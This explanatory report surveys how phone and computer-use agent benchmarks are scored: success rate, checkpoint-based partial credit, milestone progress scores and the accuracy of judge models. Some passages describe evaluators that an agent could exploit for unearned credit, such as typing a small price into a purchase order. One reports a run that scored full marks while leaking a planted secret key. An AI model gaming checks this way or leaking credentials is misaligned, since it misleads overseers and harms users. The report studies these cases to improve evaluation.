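# Scoring Phone and Computer-Use Agents Beyond Success Rate: Partial Progress, Step Budgets and Model-Call Counts

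## How phone and computer agents are run and marked

Phone and computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a device's screen, much as a person would, with actions such as tapping icons, filling in forms and moving files between windows. Each agent is built around a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The model operates the device through a surrounding program, the agent framework, which takes screenshots, passes them to the model, keeps a history of the run and turns the model's replies into taps and keystrokes. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The main figure reported is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent finishes.

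Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern of giving an agent a working device and marking the state it leaves the device in. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks for 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks for an Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP.

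### The loop and its units

One task of the kind found in AndroidWorld is to create an event in the app Simple Calendar Pro on 20 October at 14:00, with the title "Dentist", the description "Bring insurance card" and a length of 30 minutes. The framework sends the model this instruction and the current screen, as a screenshot, an interface tree (a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on display, which operating systems produce for accessibility tools) or both. The model returns an action in a fixed format, such as a command to open the calendar app. The framework carries out the command, waits for the screen to settle and captures it again. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or impossible, or the run reaches its step budget, the largest number of steps allowed.

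Xie and colleagues model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The device is in a state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a*, which moves the device to a new state *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*). At the end, a reward function scores the run between 0 and 1. The process is partially observable because a screenshot shows the month view of the calendar but not the database where the app stores its events, though the program that marks the run can read that database.

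Suppose adding the dentist appointment takes eight actions: open the app, tap 20 October, tap the plus button, type the title, type the description, set the hour, set the length, save. The agent also sends a closing message that the task is done, which the counts below leave out. An *action* is one such operation on the device. A *step* is one pass of the loop, in which the agent observes the screen and then acts. A *model call* is one request to a model. A *token* is a unit of model input or output, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Images also take up tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. In the simplest framework, the numbers of actions, steps and model calls are equal, which is why people mix them up.

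The numbers of actions, steps and model calls can differ. M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built for their benchmark, makes two calls in each step. The first picks the action. After the framework executes it, the second compares the screens from before and after and writes a short summary for the history. Other frameworks use batching, where the model issues several actions in one step without a new look at the screen. The table applies this to the dentist appointment, using an invented flat figure of 3,100 tokens per call.

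| Framework | Actions | Steps | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action and one call per step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24,800 |
| One action per step, with a second call to reflect | 8 | 8 | 16 | 49,600 |
| Title and description in one batch; hour, length and save in another | 8 | 5 | 5 | 15,500 |

All three agents perform the same actions on the phone. The reflecting agent takes as many steps as the plain one but makes twice as many model calls. The batching agent has the lowest count on every measure except actions, but it doesn't see the screen between the actions in a batch. If the dialog for the hour fails to open, the remaining actions land on the wrong screen. The flat token figure also understates actual use. Over eight steps, a framework that keeps every old screenshot in the prompt makes the model process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 screenshots, compared with 8 for one that sends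 only the latest.

Published papers differ in how they use these words. In OSWorld, an "action" is a string of Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard. The code can contain a loop, so one "action" can produce dozens of clicks, which in the table's terms is one step with many actions.

### Checking the final state

Success rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. Deciding what counts as a pass takes more work. AndroidWorld's text-message task shows how a program can do it. Before the run, the benchmark resets the phone's clock to a fixed moment in October 2023, empties the message database and draws a random phone number and message text. Afterwards, the checker searches the messaging app's database for a message with that number and text, and passes the run if it finds one. OSWorld works similarly, with 134 checking functions that fetch items such as a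 finished spreadsheet or the browser's stored cookies and test them against what the task required.

This kind of marking doesn't depend on the route the agent took, which is mostly a good thing. But a checker catches only what its author thought to test. In the pseudocode that Rawles and colleagues print, the text-message check tests only whether the right message exists, so an agent that first texted a stranger by mistake and then texted the right person would pass.

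The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. Some checkers were too strict. One car-hire task specifies pickup "from the 10th to the 11th", but its checker also requires noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions. Others were too lax. In one task, a user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet cells are too big, and the checker accepts any lower zoom level, including a useless 10%. The review also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks from a command line alone, and replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. A high score therefore doesn't measure only skill with a graphical screen.

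About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks a feature the task requires, and the correct response is to report that the task is infeasible. An agent that did this on the first step of every task would therefore score about 8%.

Published success rates can also include partial credit. A few AndroidWorld tasks combine two smaller ones, such as turning on WiFi and opening an app, and completing only one earns 0.5. The best result in the original paper was 30.6% of 116 tasks, or about 35.5 tasks, so it evidently includes some half marks. OSWorld's reward function also allows decimals below 1. Both benchmarks otherwise score tasks as all or nothing, but these exceptions are a reason to check the scoring rules before comparing two success rates.

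The success rate also varies when the agent stays the same. Rawles and colleagues ran M3A three times with different random numbers, names and dates in the tasks, and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

### Comparing actions with a recording

Live devices are slow to run and laborious to set up. Offline scoring, an older and easier method, does not need them. Someone records a person doing the task, screen by screen. The scorer then shows the model each recorded screen, asks for the next action and compares the answer with what the person did.

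Suppose that the person who recorded the dentist appointment tapped 20 October and then the plus button. An agent that taps the plus button first and picks the date inside the form will create exactly the same event. Offline, its second action counts as an error, and the scorer moves on to the next recorded screen, which the agent's own choice would not have produced. If the agent matches the recording everywhere else, it gets 7 actions out of 8, or 87.5%. If the rule requires every action to match, the agent fails a task that it knew how to do. Xie and colleagues object that such scoring "wrongfully penalizes alternative correct solutions".

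Offline scores can also err in the other direction, because the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes. If an agent picks the right action 95% of the time, its errors are independent and it can't repair any of them, it will finish 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of eight-action tasks. An agent that notices and undoes its errors will do better, but a recording can't test that ability. Rawles and colleagues also make this point, and add that real apps do not always respond the same way twice.

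The advantage of offline scoring is breadth. AndroidControl, a collection of recorded demonstrations, covers 15,283 tasks in 833 apps, while AndroidWorld covers 116 tasks in 20 apps. Rawles and colleagues accept that scores on such recordings correlate with performance on real devices, which may be enough for quick comparisons during development. A check on the final state is better evidence of whether an agent can do a job, and the success rates that developers now quote are based on this check.

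### What one pass or fail leaves out

Here are four invented runs at the dentist appointment. The event has five fields to get right: date, hour, title, description and length.

| Run | Steps | Fields correct | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once and reports that it cannot do the task | 0 | 0 of 5 | Fail |
| Fills in everything but the length, then saves | 7 | 4 of 5 | Fail |
| Completes the event without a slip | 8 | 5 of 5 | Pass |
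| Opens the wrong month, types the title into the description, deletes it, loses the form, starts again, gets there | 40 | 5 of 5 | Pass |

The success rate is 50%, which counts the immediate stop and the near miss equally as failures, and the clean run and the muddled 40-step run equally as successes. This is a bigger problem when comparing agents. If one agent produced the immediate stop and the muddled run, and another produced the near miss and the clean run, both would have a success rate of 50%. Yet the first would have got five of ten fields right and needed 40 steps for its only success, while the second would have got nine of ten right and needed 8 steps.

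Strict marking is defensible because a partly correct result can be worse for the user than none. An appointment with the wrong length can run into the next one, and a user who trusts the agent's report will not notice until it does, whereas the agent that gave up at once left no false entry in the calendar. Knowing that an agent got four fields out of five right is still useful to its developer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a version of the benchmark that tracks the agent's progress through each task, argues that an agent that goes wrong when typing needs a different remedy from one that clicks in the wrong place, and that a mark on the end state does not tell them apart.

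In 2024, the best model that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed 72.36%. With scores that low, counting successes separated agents well enough. The *OSWorld* page of XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, records a large round of corrections in July 2025, after which the benchmark was renamed OSWorld-Verified. The lab lists a result as verified when it has run the agent itself or has received records of the runs from an institution it trusts. Scores on the corrected version have risen steeply. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the lab's official results, on 7 August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, each with up to 100 steps per task. An agent framework from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can write code as well as click, led the table at 90.2%.

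When scores are this high, success rate barely distinguishes the top models. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own reports puts four Anthropic models between 83.4% and 85.4%. On the 361 tasks that most evaluations use (eight others depend on Google Drive and often fail to load), that two-point gap is about seven tasks, while Epoch AI's estimate implies that about 36 tasks have serious errors. The comparison is rough, because the lab has kept fixing tasks and a checker can be too lax, which raises scores, or too strict, which lowers them. Still, each of the top three entries on the official table comes from a single run, and I would not read much into a two-point gap.

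The tasks are also short. Most need fewer than ten actions, and the median is six, according to an analysis that Epoch AI cites. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a successor, are much longer, taking a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours by Epoch AI's account. Claude Fable 5.1 met every requirement in only 41.7% of attempts on that benchmark, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In tasks this long, an agent can make substantial progress without finishing, and it can also waste many steps.

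Benchmark designers have supplemented success rate with progress scores, step limits and counts of resources used. A progress score gives credit for the parts of a task that the agent completed, so a run that nearly succeeded would score higher than one that stopped immediately. A step limit ends a run after a set number of steps, so a limit of 30 would turn a success that took forty steps into a failure. A count of steps, model calls, tokens or money spent would still treat that run as a success but record how much it used.

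## Partial credit from checks on the final state

Of the four dentist runs above, one filled in everything but the length and another stopped immediately, yet both failed. The simplest fix is to still check the final state, but test each of the event's five fields separately, which gives the first of these runs 4/5. Each test is a *checkpoint*, and a run's *partial score* is the share of checkpoints it passes, weighted if some count for more.

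*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring method for computer work that takes people hours. Its 108 tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each. The paper reports the partial score beside the success rate, which remains its main figure.

### How OSWorld 2.0 marks a task

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a user who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford. It must look up the right account codes in the employer's guidelines, find the receipts in the user's email and compare them with the bank statement. The claim also needs the user's employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. The agent must then build the attachments, fill in the form and submit it. One run took 493 steps and scored 0.76. The agent submitted the claim, but with the wrong location for the daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments.

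In a talk written up in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), lead author Mengqi Yuan explains that each checkpoint's weight reflects its importance and difficulty. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while correctly completing the item that the whole task depends on earns much more.

The evaluator, the program that scores the run, reads the state of the machine after the agent has stopped and tests each checkpoint separately. It imposes no order, so an agent can collect the receipts before or after reading the guidelines. An agent can also get the beginning of a task wrong and still earn credit at the end. Yuan points out that some checkpoints do have a natural order, since nobody can complete a calculation without first collecting the numbers, but the scoring does not enforce it. Scoring the steps an agent took requires a record of the run, and usually a different kind of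 evaluator.

Most checkpoints are ordinary code that reads a file or an application's stored data. Code is poorly suited to checking whether an email fits its context or an edited image looks right, so a language model, called a judge model, reads those results and answers a yes-or-no checklist. Judge models determine 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. Yuan and colleagues compared judge models with human markers on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they then used as the judge for all their runs, agreed with the humans on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints.

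If that rate holds across the benchmark, judge errors affect roughly 0.2% of the total credit (1.5% of 11.53%), which hardly matters for a partial score. They affect the success rate more, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail a task the agent completed.

### Unearned credit, and good work marked wrong

Each added checkpoint is another place where scoring can go wrong. The OSWorld 2.0 team put each task through three rounds of checks. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring rules, and two people completed the task from start to finish. Several leading agents then attempted it, and the team searched their trajectories for gaps in the rules.

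One aim was to find credit that an agent could collect without doing what the user asked. Suppose a task asks for the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the points along the way. A driving route through the same points would score just as well unless the evaluator also checked the mode of travel. *Anchor (2026)* describes a similar problem in purchasing tasks. The agent can edit the price on a purchase order, so an evaluator that added up those prices would reward an agent for typing a small number. Anchor's evaluator instead computes spending from the vendors' actual offers, and a second check tests whether the typed price matches the offer.

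Conversely, an evaluator may reject good work over a harmless formatting difference. Where the range of acceptable answers was small, Yuan and colleagues loosened the comparison or used a judge model to make it. Otherwise, they tightened the instruction or removed the task.

Some scoring errors remained. In a student-visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000. It asked the simulated user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost credit, which the authors attribute to a fault in how the evaluator normalised its data. They also labelled problems in four models' runs, and judged that a mismatch between the intended and recorded states had plausibly contributed to the failure in 33 to 46 of each model's 108 runs (31% to 43%). The label also covers expired sessions and environment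 resets, but the share is large enough to make me cautious about small differences between agents.

An agent can also get credit for checks that the starting state already passes. If the dentist appointment task had a sixth check, that all other appointments are unchanged, an agent that quit immediately would score 1/6. The training method in *ProCredit (2026)* avoids this by counting only checks that fail before the agent acts, so progress starts at zero. Benchmark designers can test for the problem by running the evaluator on an untouched machine. *Anchor* reports a score of zero on all 300 of its tasks in this test, and *Trace2World (2026)* requires the test for the simulated apps it builds.

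Dropping the sixth check altogether would be a mistake, since an agent could then delete the rest of the calendar at no cost. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, turn such checks into penalties. They separate critical checks, which cover the core of the request, from non-critical ones, which cover matters such as style and unwanted changes. With *c* as the mean score on the critical checks and *d* as the mean on the others, the score where both kinds exist is

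max(0, *c* − 0.3 × (1 − *d*)).

An untouched file scores 0 because *c* = 0, even though its original content is intact. An agent that does everything the user asked but fails every non-critical check scores 0.7.

### One task under several formulas

The success rate, *S*, is here the share of the *N* tasks in which a run passes every checkpoint.

Let *w* be the weight of a checkpoint, and let *x* be 1 if the run passed it and 0 if not. The score for one task is Σ*wx* / Σ*w*. The benchmark's partial score *P* is the unweighted average of these task scores, so a task with 60 checkpoints counts as much as a task with six.

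Other ways of adding up the same checks are also reasonable. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task is divided into about six parts, and each part into several checks. (The paper calls the parts "checkpoints", but in this report a checkpoint is a single check.) One task, a presentation on the history of video games for a 7th-grade class, has six checks on the title slide, eight on the content slides, four on the summary slide and four on the images.

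Two invented runs at this task both pass every check on the title and summary slides. Run A also passes six of the eight content checks but only one of the four image checks. Run B passes three content checks and all four image checks. In the table, *n* is the number of checks in a part and *k* is the number passed. The last row, which is not from KNOWS, applies the weighted formula with each image check counting three times as much as any other check.

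| Measure | Calculation for one task | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole parts | share of parts with *k* = *n* | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Fractions of parts | average of *k*/*n* over the parts | 75% | 84.4% |
| Fraction of all checks | Σ*k* / Σ*n* | 17/22 = 77.3% | 17/22 = 77.3% |
| Weighted partial score | Σ*wx* / Σ*w* | 19/30 = 63.3% | 25/30 = 83.3% |

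Runs A and B both pass 17 of 22 checks. B scores the same as A, 9 points higher or 25 points higher, depending on how the benchmark combines the checks.

For all seven agents Gill and colleagues tested, the fraction of all checks passed is lower than the average over parts, even though they rank the fraction of all checks as the loosest of their three partial measures. The likely reason is that agents do worst on the parts with many checks, which weigh more in the overall fraction.

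Partial credit can also change rankings. GPT-5.5, working only from the text of the interface, completed 20.6% of parts in full, while Claude Opus 4.7, which also had screenshots, completed 16.7%. But Opus completed a slightly larger fraction of each part on average, 42.5% compared with 41.9% for GPT-5.5.

### Separating progress from finishing

A partial score includes the finished tasks, so an agent can raise it either by finishing more tasks or by getting further on those it leaves unfinished. Some short algebra separates the two. Suppose an agent finishes *F* tasks out of *N*. Each of those has a partial score of 1. Let *U* be the average partial score on the other *N* − *F* tasks. All the scores together then add up to *F* + (*N* − *F*) × *U*. Dividing by *N*, and writing *S* for *F*/*N*, gives

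*P* = *S* + (1 − *S*) × *U*, and so *U* = (*P* − *S*) / (1 − *S*).

The table applies this to three models that Yuan and colleagues ran with batching and a limit of 500 steps. Newer models have since scored far higher, but these three ran under the same conditions.

| Agent | Success (*S*) | Partial score (*P*) | Mean credit on unfinished tasks (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43.1% |
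| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42.0% |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.3 points of partial score, yet the two earn almost the same credit on the tasks they leave unfinished. If GPT-5.5 had matched Opus's 20.6% completion rate and still earned 42.0% on the rest, its partial score would have been 53.9%. Opus's higher completion rate therefore accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.3 points. The paper also concludes that Opus's advantage is in turning progress into finished tasks.

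When an agent completes the tasks it was closest to finishing, those tasks no longer count toward *U*, and the average for the remaining unfinished tasks falls. Similar values of *U* therefore do not show that two agents get equally far on the same hard task, which would require a task-by-task comparison. The difference in success is also only about eight tasks out of 108. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, each success rate has a standard error of three to four points.

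Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score because it got further on the tasks it did not finish.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions for a single model. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium and maximum thinking, the reasoning a model does before it acts. From medium to maximum, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its success rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. By the formula above, credit on unfinished tasks rose from 27% to 36%.

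Success fell by only one task, from ten finished to nine, and even that may be an error in the table. When Yuan and colleagues break down the results at maximum thinking by task length, the finished tasks add up to ten. The gain in partial credit is much larger, but there is no sign that it led to more finished tasks.

### Why partial scores run so far ahead of success

Part of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities, as with chains of actions. An agent that passes each of 27 independent checkpoints with probability *q* finishes the task with probability *q*²⁷. That is 76% when *q* is 99%, 44% when it is 97%, and about 6% when it is 90%.

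The published results show that real checkpoints are far from independent, though. At Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, the formula predicts one finished task in about 11 million, but Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of tasks, or about 22 of 108. With independent checks, it would have needed to pass 94.3% of them to finish that many. At the other extreme, if the checks in each task always passed or failed together, the success rate would equal the partial score of 54.8%, so the actual rate lies between the two extremes. The calculation is rough because the checks carry different weights and their number varies from task to task, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large gap between the formula's prediction and the actual success rate.

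The results of checks on the same task are correlated for two reasons. Some tasks are easier than others, so an agent may pass nearly every check in one and few in another. One mistake can also make several checks fail. An agent that misreads a hotel receipt can get both the expense line and the claim total wrong, and if it never saves a file, every check on the file's contents fails.

The runs that scored zero also show that the checks don't pass or fail independently. If GPT-5.5 had passed about half of its checks independently, it would have failed all 27 checks in a task about once in 100 million attempts. Yuan and colleagues report in the main text that 19% of its runs scored zero, while the counts in an appendix table imply about 6%. Either rate is far too high for the checks to be independent.

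The average pass rate is therefore a poor guide for developers to how close an agent is to finishing its tasks. A partial score of 50% could come from an agent that completes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest, or from one that gets halfway through every task and finishes none. Completion also depends on task length. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes.

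### When partial credit helps, and when it misleads

Partial scores are most useful when nearly every agent fails. On KNOWS, six of the seven agents finished no tasks, so their success rates are identical, but the average fraction of parts they completed ranges from 17.0% to 49.5%. The leaderboard site Steel.dev ranks OSWorld 2.0 entries by partial score for this reason, whereas Epoch AI charts the success rate, so the two sites can order the same agents differently.

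Separate checks also help to locate failures. The strongest agent on KNOWS, Perplexity's AI browser Comet, passed 83% of the checks that required an exact match, such as a particular value in a cell, but only 65% of those on position and overlap. On the 45 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need precise placement or visual comparison, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, against 43.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the higher success rate, 13.3% against 11.1%, but that is a difference of only one task, so I would trust the partial score more here.

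There is some evidence that partial scores match what people mean by progress. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare two to four attempts at each of 30 PowerPoint tasks, ranging from no progress to perfect completion, and compared the automatic scores with those levels of progress. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.77. The people who made the attempts had also helped build the benchmark, so the comparison tests whether the scoring works as its designers intended, not whether users would agree with it.

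The weights are a weaker point because someone has to choose them. *InfraBench (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, derives them from results instead. If a share *p* of all recorded attempts pass a check, its weight is (1 − *p*) + 0.1, so weights range from 0.1 for a check that every attempt passes to 1.1 for one that none pass. Easy checks can substantially inflate a plain average. In one case, an agent passed seven of eight checks but missed the hardest, and the weighting lowered its score from 0.875 to about 0.53.

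The method's weights reflect what agents find difficult, which is not necessarily what matters to the user. The weights also depend on which agents were tested, so the InfraBench team freezes them to keep new entries from changing old scores.

A more serious objection is that a product can be mostly right and still useless. Gill and colleagues show a slide deck by Comet that they describe as a visual mess nobody could use. It scored 0.54 on the average fraction of parts and 0.59 on the fraction of all checks. On the stricter measure, whole parts completed, it scored 0.14, which is much closer to the impression the deck makes.

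The expense claim that scored 0.76 raises the same problem. The agent did most of the work, and a user who caught the errors before submission might have fixed them in minutes. But the agent had already submitted the claim, so the user may now have to withdraw or correct it, and the score doesn't correspond to the share of the expenses that will be reimbursed.

Some benchmarks deal with this by making certain checks compulsory. In *Bank-World (2026)*, which covers banking work, an agent that fails a mandatory check gets zero reward for the task, whatever else it got right. Gandhi and colleagues considered a similar rule for PowerPoint and rejected it, because it gave no credit to an agent that had added the right shape to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. Both choices make sense for their purpose, since a developer wants to know that the agent found and drew the shape, but a transfer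 to the wrong account does not bring a bank customer any closer to what they wanted.

Even a perfect score covers only what the designers chose to check. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a site for sharing code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every checkpoint and scored 1.0, but it also uploaded a secret access key that the designers had planted in the project. A safety check caught the leak, but OSWorld 2.0 reports safety checks separately from the task score, so the run still counts as a complete success.

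## Progress scores from the path taken, and the judges that assign them

OSWorld 2.0's evaluator can open the files and application data on the test machine. But a travel or shopping app keeps its records on the company's servers, where a benchmark can't read them, so the only evidence of what an agent did there is what appeared on the screen. Several benchmarks therefore score the trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations and actions. Their designers list *milestones*, intermediate states the agent should reach, and count how many each run reached.

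### What the last screen leaves out

In *AndroidLens*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask phone agents to compare the price of a day's car hire on two Chinese apps, Fliggy and Meituan, and to stop on the final page of the cheaper offer. An agent that never opens Meituan may stop on the right page by luck, and only the earlier screens show that it didn't compare the prices.

The last screen can also make a successful run look like a failure. Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A3* that a pop-up may cover the relevant part of the screen just after the agent has finished. In a long task, an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal can leave as little to inspect as one that fails at the first, so a check on the finished product gives both zero. Zhilin Wang and colleagues built OSWorld-Pro partly to distinguish such runs.

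Progress scoring is older than these benchmarks. Mobile-Env, a phone test platform from 2023, could give intermediate rewards when an agent reached predefined events during a task. AgentBoard, a 2024 collection of multi-turn tasks for language-model agents, introduced a "progress rate", the highest share of subgoals the agent has met at any point in the run.

### Four ways to mark a phone agent's route

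AndroidLens has 571 tasks, which take 26 steps on average. Annotators carried out each task by hand and split it into subtasks. They recorded the page on which each subtask ends, together with the text and state of the element that proves it, and these records are the milestones. Cao and colleagues ran 110 of the tasks live on phones, with at most 50 steps per attempt, and marked the runs as follows:

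1. A program cuts the trajectory into segments of ten steps.
2. A judge model, GPT-4o, receives the first segment and the first milestone. It answers whether the run reached that milestone and, if so, at which step.
3. After a yes, the search for the next milestone starts from the following step. After a no, the judge receives the next segment and looks for the same milestone again.
4. Where order doesn't matter, as with filtering by price and filtering by brand, the judge receives the whole group of milestones at once.

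A run succeeds if it reaches every milestone. If it reaches *m* of a task's *M* milestones, its progress is *m*/*M*. The benchmark's Average Task Progress is the mean of *m*/*M* over all tasks. The agent can take any path from one milestone to the next.

Mobile-Agent-E, a framework with separate modules for planning and memory, scored highest on both measures. It finished 14 of the 110 tasks (12.73%), with an Average Task Progress of 50.47%. The progress score also distinguishes between agents that rarely finish a task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed none but reached 29.89% of the milestones on average. The two measures rank some agents differently. AgentCPM-GUI-8B finished two tasks and UI-Venus-Navi-7B finished seven, but AgentCPM made slightly more progress (40.39% against 39.08%).

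Chai and colleagues call their milestones "essential states", and either a person or GPT-4o writes them. A flight search on Booking.com has seven: the app is open, one-way is selected, the departure city, arrival city, date and number of adults are correct, and the results are showing. The judge model checks a few consecutive screens at a time, in a window that slides from the start of the run to the end, and records every essential state it finds. The score is the fraction of the listed states that it finds. The score doesn't depend on the order of the states or the menus used to reach them, so an agent may enter the date before or after the cities.

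The best agent on A3, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, completed 21.9% of the 201 tasks by the judge's count and achieved 46.5% of the essential states. It completed none of the 30 hardest tasks but still achieved 41.8% of their essential states. Some of that credit is easy to earn. In the flight example, opening the app earns a seventh of the marks.

Rules can replace the judge model. For the 1,080 tasks in *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts studied recorded solutions and wrote conditions that a program can test. To get a random new avatar on the video site Bilibili, for example, the agent must tap "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle". The program finds each button in the interface tree and checks that the tap fell inside it. The agent can reach the avatar page by any route. The rules don't require the conditions to be met in a particular order, although the app often does, as in this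 example. To make sure that the rules accept different solutions, annotators and an agent produced at least five runs of each task, and experts revised the conditions where the verdicts were wrong.

A run's sub-condition score is the share of these conditions that it meets. On 60 long tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a success rate of 15.0% and a sub-condition score of 45.25%. On the shorter everyday tasks, the figures were much closer, at 60.97% and 64.84%. Success on this benchmark also requires the agent to declare that it has finished, but the sub-condition score doesn't depend on how the run ended. An agent that meets every condition but keeps going until the step limit therefore fails the task with a perfect sub-condition score.

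*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the path an agent takes to decide whether it passes or fails. The benchmark has 350 tasks across 94 commercial apps. Many instructions are open-ended, such as a request to play something funny, so each task has a guideline that lists the required operations, the standard for any written or visual output, and things the agent must not do, such as making a payment that the user only wanted to preview. The judge, GRADE, first goes through the run screen by screen and notes the actions, confirmed facts, comparisons and obstacles that bear on the task. It then checks these notes against the guideline. It reports a verdict and the requirements the agent missed, but computes no partial score. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 62.0% of the tasks.

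| Benchmark | Who writes the milestones | Does order matter? | Other routes | What marks the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidLens | Human annotators | Yes, except within marked groups | Any path between milestones | GPT-4o, ten steps at a time |
| A3 | A person or GPT-4o | No | Any | A judge model with a sliding window |
| MobileBench-OL | Human experts | No order stated | Any path that meets the conditions | Rules on screen elements and taps |
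| AndroidDaily | The benchmark's team, as guidelines | Only where the task requires it | Any | GRADE, on notes from the whole run |

### What happens to skipped and undone milestones

Suppose a task has five milestones and a run reaches all but the second. A3's method gives it 4/5. If the milestones are ordered, the AndroidLens method gives it 1/5, because the judge searches the rest of the trajectory for the second milestone and never checks for the later ones. The low score is reasonable if the later work depended on the missing milestone. But if the agent did reach the second milestone and the judge overlooked it, that one mistake lowers the score from 5/5 to 1/5.

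Neither method takes back credit it has already given. Suppose the milestones for the dentist appointment are an open event form, the right title, description, hour and length, and a saved event. An agent that fills in the form correctly and then closes it without saving reaches five of the six, for a progress score of 83%. The calendar is still empty, so a check of the five fields in the final state would give zero. A developer would want to know that this agent can fill in forms, but it has done nothing for the user.

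Progress scores from the route and partial scores from the final state therefore aren't comparable, even when both appear as a percentage of subgoals.

### How often the phone judges are wrong

To test GRADE, Sui and colleagues had people review 879 runs in three rounds. GRADE's verdict matched theirs in 87.37% of cases.

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE: pass | 188 | 86 |
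| GRADE: fail | 25 | 580 |

Most of these runs were failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with people in 666 cases, or 75.8%. GRADE does better, but 86 of its 274 passes, or 31%, went to runs that people had failed. It puts the success rate on this sample at 31.2%, compared with 24.2% when people judge the runs. This gap suggests that the published rates are somewhat high, but the error for any one agent could be larger or smaller, so subtracting seven points from Gemini 3 Flash's 62.0% would not reliably correct it.

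MobileBench-OL's rules err less often, and in the opposite direction. When people rechecked all 1,080 runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, they agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts. The rules had rejected 22 good runs and accepted five bad ones, which lowered the measured success rate from 51.5% to 49.9%. But writing conditions for every task is laborious, and an app update can break them.

The choice of model inside the judge makes a large difference. GRADE normally runs on Gemini 3 Pro. When GPT-4o replaced it under the same guidelines, agreement with people fell to 65.6%, and the judge passed 279 of the 666 failed runs. AndroidLens also uses GPT-4o as its judge. Cao and colleagues have it check one milestone or a small group of milestones against ten steps at a time, which is easier than following a whole run, but their progress scores still deserve some caution. In Chai and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o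 agreed with people on 86% of 50 tasks. They estimate that a vote among several judge models raises this above 92%.

Nearly all of these errors come from missed details. A judge that overlooks a wrong item or an unmet condition will pass the run. People miss such details too. On 100 runs that Sui and colleagues chose for being hard to judge, five non-experts working without the guidelines matched the experts' verdicts only 49% to 60% of the time. With the guidelines, they matched 56% to 67% of the time, and GRADE matched 73% of the time.

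### OSWorld-Pro's labels for every step

All these comparisons concern the verdict on a whole task, but a progress score depends on many smaller verdicts within the task. OSWorld-Pro, published in September 2026, provides human labels for those smaller verdicts. It has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. In one task, the agent prepares a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a report that uses the spreadsheet's figures, and a slide deck that reuses its chart.

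A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them. Order matters more here than on the phone benchmarks. Annotators reordered subgoals that were out of sequence and dropped tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another. They could assign a step only to the subgoal the agent was already working on or to the next one. The agent can choose how to complete each subgoal.

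The annotators worked through recorded runs and answered four questions about every step:

- Which subgoal is the agent working on?
- Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
- Did the step make progress towards it?
- Did the step complete it?

This produced 67,264 labels across about 16,800 steps. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. One task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, so people can't mark every new agent's runs. Wang and colleagues therefore use a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which receives the entire trajectory in one request.

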